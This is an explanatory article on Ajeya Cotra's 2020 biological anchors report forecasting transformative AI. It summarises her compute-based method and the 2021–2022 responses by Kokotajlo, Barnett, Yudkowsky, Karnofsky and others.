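# Responses to Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors Report on AI Timelines, 2020 to 2022

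## What did Cotra's 2020 report calculate?

An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of power. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), posted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report of over 200 pages, including appendices, that calculated a timeline explicitly. Cotra used the computation of brains and of evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world economy. She then worked out when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. Some critics kept her method and changed her inputs, while others thought the method could not work at all. Cotra revised the date herself two years later.

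The date mattered to Open Philanthropy because it funded work on AI risks. In May 2021 Cotra said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that the foundation mainly wanted to know whether such a system could plausibly arrive within ten to twenty years, with a probability in the tens of percent. If so, it could aim its grants at institutions and kinds of AI that already existed. If the system was 40 to 80 years off, slow investments such as work with high school students would look better.

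Cotra told Filan that writers in the 1990s, such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, had also started from the brain, estimating how much computation it does and when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Their estimates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the computation needed, because a computer that could run a mind is of little use until someone finds the right program. Modern AI developers search for that program through training, which takes far more computation than running the result.

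Cotra posted the report as *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, a web forum where many people concerned with AI risk write. She asked for feedback, described the numbers as "very much in flux", and warned that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. She included a Python model and spreadsheets so that anyone could try other numbers, and several of her critics later did.

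### The event and the method

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made this measurable by tying it to economic growth. With TAI, the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, and it is a little broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term for AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Cotra needed something more definite for the calculation, so she pictured a single trained model that would bring about this acceleration once many copies of it were at work. She thought a "virtual human" who could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and possibly more than enough.

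The unit of computation throughout is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Because the quantities differ so much, people in this debate count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Her estimate, the training requirement, is a probability distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude. She then lowered the requirement year by year for algorithmic progress, as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Separately, she projected how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year. That amount rises because a dollar buys more computation (price-performance) and because developers spend more. Each possible requirement,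 after the reduction for algorithmic progress, becomes affordable in the year when the project can first buy that much computation. Cotra repeated this across the whole distribution to get the probability that training a transformative model would be affordable by a given year.

### The six anchors

Cotra used biology only in the first step. A biological anchor is an estimate of the training requirement based on a biological quantity. She used six anchors because she saw no single right way to say how much computation went into "training" a human mind.

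Two of the anchors count the computation directly. The central estimate of Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith is that a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, because it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten operations. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain does at this rate over a billion seconds (32 years), the time a person takes to grow up and reach peak productivity. Cotra raised this figure by about three orders of magnitude, because machine learning needs far more data than a child does and because human artefacts usually take more resources to make than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at a time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second),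 for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three neural network anchors take the brain as a guide to the size of the model and leave the cost of training to the known behaviour of machine learning. Cotra assumed a model ten times as demanding to run as a brain, again because engineers in 2020 built less efficiently than nature, and gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The formula is

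Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act or think before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The last term is the number of these pieces that a model with P parameters needs. α is around 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

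Cotra applied the formula to a small case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She set F to 10¹¹, P to 3 × 10⁹, K to 1,700 and H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Training would therefore take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ hours of play and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices. Given that cost, she was not surprised that nobody had built such a model.

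The three anchors differ in their horizon, or how long a model must run before it gets feedback, and Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while an animal under natural selection gets it only after a lifetime, when it has reproduced or failed to. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations, so Cotra's default guess was a horizon of months or years. But she thought a shorter one might be enough, because human trainers can reward steps they expect to help later, and a long decision may break down into short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn one at a time. She therefore considered short horizons (one second to 17 minutes), medium ones (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long ones (12 days to 32 years).

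The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the assumption that running the model takes about as much computation as the human brain, but it cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
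|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running cost, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
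| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The report has six anchors, though some later accounts give a different number. Scott Alexander, for example, wrote of five in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

Cotra's three-OOM adjustment had put the lifetime median at 10²⁷ FLOP, but the median in the table is higher because she made one further correction. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. If a transformative model could be trained that cheaply, some company would already have one. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

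The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is Cotra's probability that even the evolution anchor is too low, so that none of the anchors provides enough computation to train TAI with 2020 methods. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%, since AI systems had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than it took to evolve them. She assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive this century.

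She told Filan that the weights were the "most subjective and fraught" part of the exercise. As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight. This hardly changed the chance of TAI within 30 years, so the median depends little on the weights. It did substantially change the chances for the next five or ten years, which Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative task. She argued that nobody can tune methods directly on a task that no model can yet do, and that such a task may need progress on several separate problems.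 Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, lists her halving times as 2 to 3.5 years. She also capped the total gain for each anchor. Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and her estimate of it later proved much too low.

The other two trends concern money. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts it at $233 billion for 2021, and in Cotra's model the ceiling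 grows by 3% a year.

In the report's medium-horizon anchor, the median training requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. It halves every two years, up to a total reduction of three orders of magnitude. The report projects that a dollar will buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
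| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2043 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | about $445 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | about $460 billion | 3.6 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The required computation first falls within the largest project's budget between 2043 and 2044. In 2025 it is about 13 million times what that project can pay for. Better algorithms narrow the gap by a factor of nearly 180, cheaper computing by about 170 and larger budgets by about 450, so no single trend accounts for most of the change.

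After that, progress slows because the algorithmic gains end in 2040 and spending reaches its ceiling around 2042. Nearly all further progress comes from cheaper computing. If better algorithms lowered the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP on the same schedule, it would become affordable only around 2070. By 2100 the richest project could buy roughly 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, so the evolution anchor's median would remain unaffordable unless better algorithms lowered it by more than four orders of magnitude.

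### The results

A 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the combined probability of TAI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the median in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a figure of roughly 15% for 2036, the year Open Philanthropy had been watching. The overall median is later than the 2043 of the worked example partly because even the anchors that require less compute have wide distributions, whose upper ends would still be too expensive in 2043, and partly because the tenth of the weight assigned to no anchor never becomes affordable. That tenth and the most expensive anchors also explain why the curve flattens out near 80%.

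All these dates estimate when the computation to train a transformative model would become affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for when TAI would arrive. She told Filan that TAI could come sooner if several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, had a transformative effect together before any single model could. It could come later if developers had the computation but lacked the data or simulated environments for training. She expected her forecasting model to overstate the chance of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and to understate it in the long run, when researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Because of this long-run understatement, Epoch AI suggested reading the result as a "soft upper bound", a date by which TAI is likely though not certain. Cotra thought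 these outside considerations were a smaller source of error than the 22 OOMs of uncertainty within the forecasting model, and her own overall probabilities in 2020 stayed close to its results.

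## How did changing the report's inputs change its date?

Critics who kept Cotra's method but changed her inputs disagreed about whether her median date was too late or too early. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, argued that it was at least ten years too late. Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argued that the median was probably too early and that her range of dates was too narrow.

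Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, had read the report several times and collected his disagreements with it. Most turned out to matter little. For example, Cotra expected the price of computation to fall more slowly than it had under Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years. When Kokotajlo put the faster trend back into her spreadsheet, the median only moved to about 2045. His largest disagreement was about the training requirement, so he dropped the rest and wrote about that.

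### How much computation is enough?

Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that somebody would have built TAI by the end of 2020 if, in 2016, a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers would have had only the ideas they really had in those years. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so their counterparts in this imagined world would get 10³⁵ FLOP.

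That amounts to asking how likely the training requirement is to be 10³⁵ FLOP or less. He chose this figure because it is roughly the median of Cotra's distribution. He checked this by measuring her graph with a ruler, and by noting that 35% of the total weight lies on each side of the medium-horizon anchor, whose own median is close to 10³⁵. Cotra's implied answer was therefore about 50%. Anyone with a higher answer should, other things being equal, expect TAI sooner than she did.

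To help readers form an opinion, Kokotajlo sketched five projects. One of them, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses, and OmegaStar would be the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimated that training it to match AlphaStar at StarCraft would take at most 10³⁰ FLOP. Training it for equally long on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam store would bring the total to around 10³⁴, about a tenth of the budget. He hoped that a network this large would learn skills that carry over between games, rather than learn each game separately. The developers could use the rest of the budget to train it to predict text, images and video from the whole internet, and to have it talk with billions of users.

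Amp(GPT-7) starts from a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video for about 10³⁴ FLOP. Its developers would then write a library of functions, each calling the model for one small job, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones or checking a claim against a web search. Functions that call other functions form what Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy, which could make plans and carry them out. He proposed running 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copying the most successful with variations, and repeating this for 50,000 generations. At 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per call, the whole process would take 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

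A commenter found two mistakes in this calculation. Running a finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), not six, and Kokotajlo had counted only one token per call. He accepted the correction. The second mistake is much larger. If a call took 1,000 tokens, the search would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, and 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for only about 2,200 bureaucracies over 2,200 generations.

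The other three projects rely less on the AI methods that were popular in 2020. Crystal Nights would breed intelligent creatures in a virtual world. It would have to use a millionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, and Kokotajlo thought this was possible if the designers started with large-brained animals and selected directly for intelligence. Skunkworks would search for new engineering designs by running simulations with a million times more computation than engineers use now. Neuromorph would simulate a human brain from a rough scan, fill in the unknown details at random, and try 100,000 variants in each of 100,000 generations.

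Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. He put the probability of TAI in this world at 90%, and said he would have answered 99% if he had ignored other people's opinions and the chance of unknown obstacles.

Kokotajlo worked through the case of somebody who puts 80% of their probability below 10³⁵ FLOP, where Cotra put 50%. He spread the extra 30 percentage points in proportion to what Cotra already had there, which multiplies every probability below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6. The new median is therefore the year by which Cotra gave TAI about a 31% chance, which is a little after 2040 and about ten years earlier than her median.

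He called this conservative, partly because his own answer was 90%. But going from 80% to 90% changes little, since the new median is then the year by which Cotra gave a 28% chance. His more important reason is that proportional scaling leaves a lot of probability just below 10³⁵ FLOP and very little just above. Someone who is nearly sure that 10³⁵ is enough should probably expect less to be enough too, and would move more of the probability towards smaller amounts. How early the date gets therefore depends mostly on how the probability is spread below 10³⁵.

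### Objections to the thought experiment

Kokotajlo ran an online poll, expecting many answers of 50% or lower, but the early respondents agreed with him. The comments were more sceptical. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if Neuromorph would work on a human brain, nobody had done it with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating 100 worms for a day in each of 100 generations would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because with so few neurons the genes can specify each one individually. Shah answered that even if they were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Kokotajlo admitted that he did not know the worm research well. He considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five, though still more likely than not to work.

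An aerospace engineer objected to Skunkworks, arguing that many problems in the field, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, are hard because they lack good experimental data, which faster computers would not provide. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He still expected more detailed simulations to be more useful, but did not know whether they would be transformative.

One reviewer objected more broadly that the examples describe what goes into the projects but not what would come out. Kokotajlo gave no reason to think 50,000 generations would be enough to produce any particular ability. A small version of Amp, with about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, would have fitted within GPT-3's training budget, but nobody had tried it. The criticism is fair, and correcting Kokotajlo's arithmetic strengthens it. His budget for Amp allows roughly 2,200 generations, not 50,000, and his description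 doesn't show whether the difference matters.

Kokotajlo answered that he could have used scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers make them larger and train them for longer, to argue for the outcomes. He had left this out partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. That was also why he had written about 12 orders of magnitude rather than 6. He had hoped that readers would explain why particular designs would fail, and later he offered an explanation himself. The GPT models had improved steadily over about five orders of magnitude, but he gave the trend a 20% chance of levelling off within the next six. In that case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and OmegaStar might too.

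Adam Shimi and colleagues, who reviewed the post, doubted that it had any bearing on the near future, since nobody was going to have a trillion times more computation soon. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect anybody to. He argued that Cotra's method only needs a probability for each possible requirement, and that someone who becomes more confident that 12 extra orders of magnitude of computation would be enough should normally become more confident about 6 as well. Shimi still disagreed, saying that learning how to make something for 10¹² dollars gives you no new reason to think that it can be made for 10⁶.

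Kokotajlo compared the problem to guessing how much steel a bridge will need. Suppose you think the answer is anywhere from 10² to 10⁹ tons, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world used 450,000 tons. You would rule out the largest amounts and spread their probability over all the rest, including the smallest.

Another reviewer answered with an example involving two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chance of scoring 1 is 50%. You then see that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Spreading the lost 25% in proportion would raise the chance of scoring 1 to 67%, but it is still 50%, because the coins are independent. The reviewer thought something similar might be true of AI, because TAI with only four extra OOMs would probably require some surprising combination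 of methods, and learning that brute force works at 12 OOMs is almost no evidence about whether such a combination exists.

The coin example shows that proportional scaling, which gave Kokotajlo his date of about 2040, is an assumption that needs a defence. He granted that the evidence might not bear equally on every amount, but he had a second argument that does not depend on scaling. Someone who gives an 80% chance to 12 OOMs being enough and only 20% to 6 being enough has to put 60% of their probability on the narrow range between them. They would have to think that the requirement is much more likely to be 11 OOMs than 13, and Kokotajlo saw no basis for such precise knowledge. The reviewer eventually agreed that the probability for small amounts should rise, though less than proportionally. That seems right, and it makes Kokotajlo's post better evidence for a somewhat earlier median than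 for TAI in the 2020s.

Carlsmith's probabilities show how much the smaller amounts matter. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra had used, put the chance that 12 OOMs would be enough at 65%, only 15 points higher than Cotra did, but he also put the chance that 6 would be enough at 25%. Kokotajlo inferred that Carlsmith's median was about 10 OOMs and entered that into a later forecasting model, which gave a 50% chance of runaway AI progress by 2033. Part of the difference from Cotra's 2050 comes from the newer model rather than from Carlsmith's probabilities.

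### How Cotra combined the anchors

These arguments all depend on the assumption that a weighted average of the anchors is the right kind of distribution to adjust. David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy who reviewed a draft in April 2020, questioned this because the anchors give conflicting estimates of the same quantity, the training requirement. He wrote that the standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result, not to average them. The product can peak where none of the originals does. If one bell curve centres on 10³¹ FLOP and another equally wide one on 10³⁸, averaging gives two humps, while multiplying gives a single narrower hump at about 3 × 10³⁴, the least unlikely value given both. Roodman did not insist on doing this mechanically, but he wanted Cotra to ask how the anchors could be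 reconciled. He preferred a single framework in which one network's learning corresponds to a lifetime and the researchers' search through possible designs corresponds to evolution.

Readers who discussed the review on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the average because they took the anchors to be rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like. A short-horizon model and a long-horizon model can't both come first, so it makes sense to weight the anchors by probability rather than multiply them. They were right, because multiplication suits independent measurements and Cotra did not offer her anchors as such. If all six anchors were equally wide bell curves on a logarithmic scale, multiplying them would also change the median little, since their product would centre on about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's median. But the tails would shrink, which would lower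 the estimated chance of TAI in the next decade or two, the figure Open Philanthropy most wanted to know.

### Hardware, algorithms and spending

Barnett accepted the training requirement, which Cotra had spent most of her time on, and examined the trends used to convert it into a date. Cotra gave the requirement a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude but used a single best guess for each of the trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Barnett pointed out that the final probabilities therefore leave out her uncertainty about these guesses and look more certain than they should. He acknowledged that Cotra had tested other values and called these forecasts tentative, and his complaint was partly about how other people used the result.

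Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection later in 2022, although his own changes made the date earlier. Alexander agreed with Hobbhahn in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He suggested that if Cotra had used distributions for these inputs, a formal test might have shown which mattered most, and she might have given more weight to very early AGI.

Barnett also thought Cotra was wrong to guess that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, since over the previous decade it had halved only every three to four. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which transistors used proportionately less power as they shrank and so could run faster. The growth of the world's leading supercomputers had slowed too. Cotra knew about the recent trend but chose a faster one because the older, quicker pace had lasted much longer and had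 survived more than one change of hardware, and because a technical adviser told her that Nvidia's newest AI chip, the A100, was a large improvement on the one before. Barnett found both reasons weak, especially the one that relied on a single chip. He gave about a 20% chance that prices would start falling robustly faster within 20 years and keep doing so for another 30, which left about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

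Over 50 years, the price of computing falls by a factor of about a million if it halves every 2.5 years, and by a factor of about 20,000 if it halves every 3.5 years. The effect on the median is smaller. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the median requirement for her medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2047 instead of 2044 if prices halve every three years from 2025, and in 2053 if they halve every four. Slower price declines delay the more expensive anchors most, because those depend on cheap computing late in the century. Barnett noted that even under Cotra's own conservative settings, nobody gets close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

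He suspected that algorithmic progress would slow as well, because researchers need hardware to test their ideas. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind much.

In the comments, a chip industry engineer gave another reason for pessimism. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A factory the Taiwanese company TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and at these rates one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The engineer agreed that this had worked so far, but doubted that manufacturers could switch to smaller factories without losing most of the benefit.

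Other commenters drew the opposite lesson from Barnett's main point. If the inputs are more uncertain than Cotra allowed, prices might fall or spending might rise faster than she assumed, so the chance of TAI by 2030 goes up along with the chance that it takes until the next century. Of Barnett's two corrections, slower hardware progress makes early TAI less likely while wider uncertainty makes it more likely, and he did not calculate which effect is larger.

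Commenters also questioned whether Barnett had used the right prices. He relied on the price of computation in general, but a company training a large model can buy chips designed for AI, connect them with faster networks and do the arithmetic with fewer digits. One commenter thought these gains might keep the price of AI computation falling faster than the general trend for perhaps ten years, though not permanently. Another pointed out that a chip's advertised speed can be a poor guide to its performance in training. The research group EleutherAI had found that the connections between its chips, rather than the chips themselves, limited how fast it could train its model GPT-NeoX-20B.

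The blogger nostalgebraist went further than Barnett and argued that Cotra's model depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any route to AI, even a simulation of evolution. The probability of TAI by 2100 is 78% with Cotra's full hardware forecast, 52% if hardware improves by a factor of only about 900, and 34% if it does not improve at all. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for a little over half of the 78%.

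Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that continued progress in hardware is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given those assumptions, the model is still useful because it estimates when TAI will arrive, not just whether it will. He added that AGI now seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. This is a good reply for the median, but nostalgebraist's objection is stronger against the figure for 2100, which depends on decades of hardware progress that nobody could confirm. Alexander thought nostalgebraist was right more generally that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. In passing, nostalgebraist had also questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress because she had little evidence for it.

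## Can brains and evolution tell us when AI will arrive?

Kokotajlo and Barnett disputed Cotra's numbers, but both accepted that one could forecast when AI will arrive from an estimate of the compute needed to train it and a few trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, rejected this method. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that forecasts based on brains or evolution have failed for decades and that Cotra's would fail for the same reason.

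The essay is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky wrote all the lines for the character called "OpenPhil". The character assumes, for example, that AGI will come from the training methods of 2020, which Cotra's report does not assume. At one point Yudkowsky could not guess the foundation's answer, so he wrote a note saying so in place of the reply. Cotra and others replied to the essay in the comments, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, also replied.

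Yudkowsky begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the retina in his 1988 book *Mind Children* to estimate that a brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would be that fast by 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. A later forecaster estimated the computation used by evolution instead of by a single brain, and Cotra estimated the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought each had corrected the previous forecaster's choice of what to measure but repeated a deeper mistake.

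### What a graph of computing power leaves out

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. He argued that only the available computing power follows a trend that anyone can plot. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

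Cotra's model does include estimates of both missing quantities, the training requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objected that both are guesses, and that putting a wide range around a guess does not make it informative.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both organisations, replied that computing power, which anyone can plot, is also the input that has changed most. The computing power used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour by only a few. Better hardware also produces better software, since researchers can run more experiments and use methods that were once too slow. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that a constant number of researchers can still make steady discoveries, so slow growth in labour does not mean slow growth in knowledge.

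Computer chess offers some evidence about whether hardware or software matters more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, compared Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995, with the modern program Stockfish 8. With modern software, a team in 1995 could have won the title using about 50 times less computation than Fritz did. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the standard of 1995, but software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs hardly improve with more computation.

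Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested as a general explanation that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. Kosoy thought this could justify treating the brain as an upper limit, if researchers can usually find a method as good as evolution's once they have as much computation. But she did not see how it justified the neural network anchors, which assume that the methods of 2020 keep improving until the network is as large as a brain. Her objection seems right, since chess gives a reason to watch hardware closely but doesn't show how much hardware a mind needs.

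### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argued that we can't infer when AGI will arrive from the brain's computation any more than from its power use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Comparing energy use looks silly because we know that neurons pump ions while chips switch transistors. He thought comparing computation would look just as silly to anyone who knew how brains and future AGIs compute.

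Karnofsky answered that he would take power consumption seriously as an anchor if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation. Performance would have to improve steadily as AI systems used more power. AI would have to reach insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and start succeeding at vision and speech as its consumption approached the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of computation is arbitrary, but a measure that ranks AI systems well may still be a poor guide to how an AI system compares with a brain.

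Yudkowsky was confident that a mind could run on much less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A fast chip can simulate a parallel machine by doing the steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always simulate a fast chip. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than physics requires. One commenter disputed that figure at length, and another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant because the argument was about the number of operations. Karnofsky would not bet that the first AGI's software would be more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, whatever is possible in principle.

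### Cheaper routes

Yudkowsky next argued that nobody would build AGI in the way Cotra's estimates assumed, because developers look for the most efficient method and know more each year. He recalled a forecast from around 2006 that put the computation done by evolution at about 10⁴³ operations. He had dismissed it as far too high because he was sure that something would replace evolutionary search, though he did not foresee what. He expected something to replace Cotra's brain-sized networks too. If AGI arrived in 2040, he thought, its makers would have found a different way of using computation rather than a faster version of the methods of 2020.

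Yudkowsky tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, at which the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. His test case was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. At Cotra's rate, the computation needed would have halved three or four times in the preceding decade, so the technology of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He thought this was plainly false, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

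Kokotajlo suggested that the rate was an average and that progress on some tasks would easily exceed it. Cotra answered by explaining what she meant by the requirement in a given year. She imagined a large team of good researchers who start in that year, work for two to five years, and can buy any amount of computation, data and unskilled labour. Such a team could invent new methods, so it would not be limited to the techniques of 2006. She thought it could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more computation, though she was not sure how much more. Her definition answers the test as Yudkowsky posed it, but it also makes her rate hard to check, because no one can observe what such a team would have achieved in 2006.

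Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that might undercut Cotra's route. In this design, a network has many separate parts and runs only a few of them on each input. He didn't expect it to succeed, but he said he would not have drawn attention to a technique he thought promising. It has since become a common design for large models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. OpenAI used the same approach in gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025. Yudkowsky was wrong about the technique, but its success supports his wider point that developers would avoid running an entire huge network. Cotra's method can still accommodate these models, since the computation they save can be counted as algorithmic progress.

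Karnofsky accepted that a completely new approach might appear, but he would not have bet on one being dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and neural networks had been a serious contender for much longer. Deep learning has remained dominant so far, but that doesn't refute Yudkowsky. He had said that AGI might come from deep learning if it came soon, around 2025, in which case Cotra's median would be wrong anyway.

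### An upper bound

In November 2021, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky had argued that the report was useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. If training a brain-sized network would work, and somebody can afford it by the 2050s, then somebody will probably have built TAI by then, either this way or in a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound that doesn't depend on which method succeeds first.

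He complained that Yudkowsky mostly criticised assumptions the report explicitly avoids, since Cotra had allowed for other routes to TAI. But Cotra herself treated the result as a rough central estimate rather than a bound.

Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, even though he read the report's median of 2052 as an upper bound. He explained that he adds some delay to any claim this dramatic because the burden of proof lies with the person making it, so the later date came from his general caution and not from the anchors. He also said that the report gave people who expected TAI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds. When a commenter pointed out that the burden of proof is different for decisions, because waiting is dangerous if TAI comes early, he agreed and said he often acted as though TAI were only 10 to 15 years away.

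Yudkowsky objected that the upper bound holds only if the expensive route works at all, and he suspected that it would not. He expected a GPT architecture enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques to plateau not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level GPT-4 would reach. Karnofsky thought that a design close to GPT's, with decades of further work, was a strong candidate for TAI.

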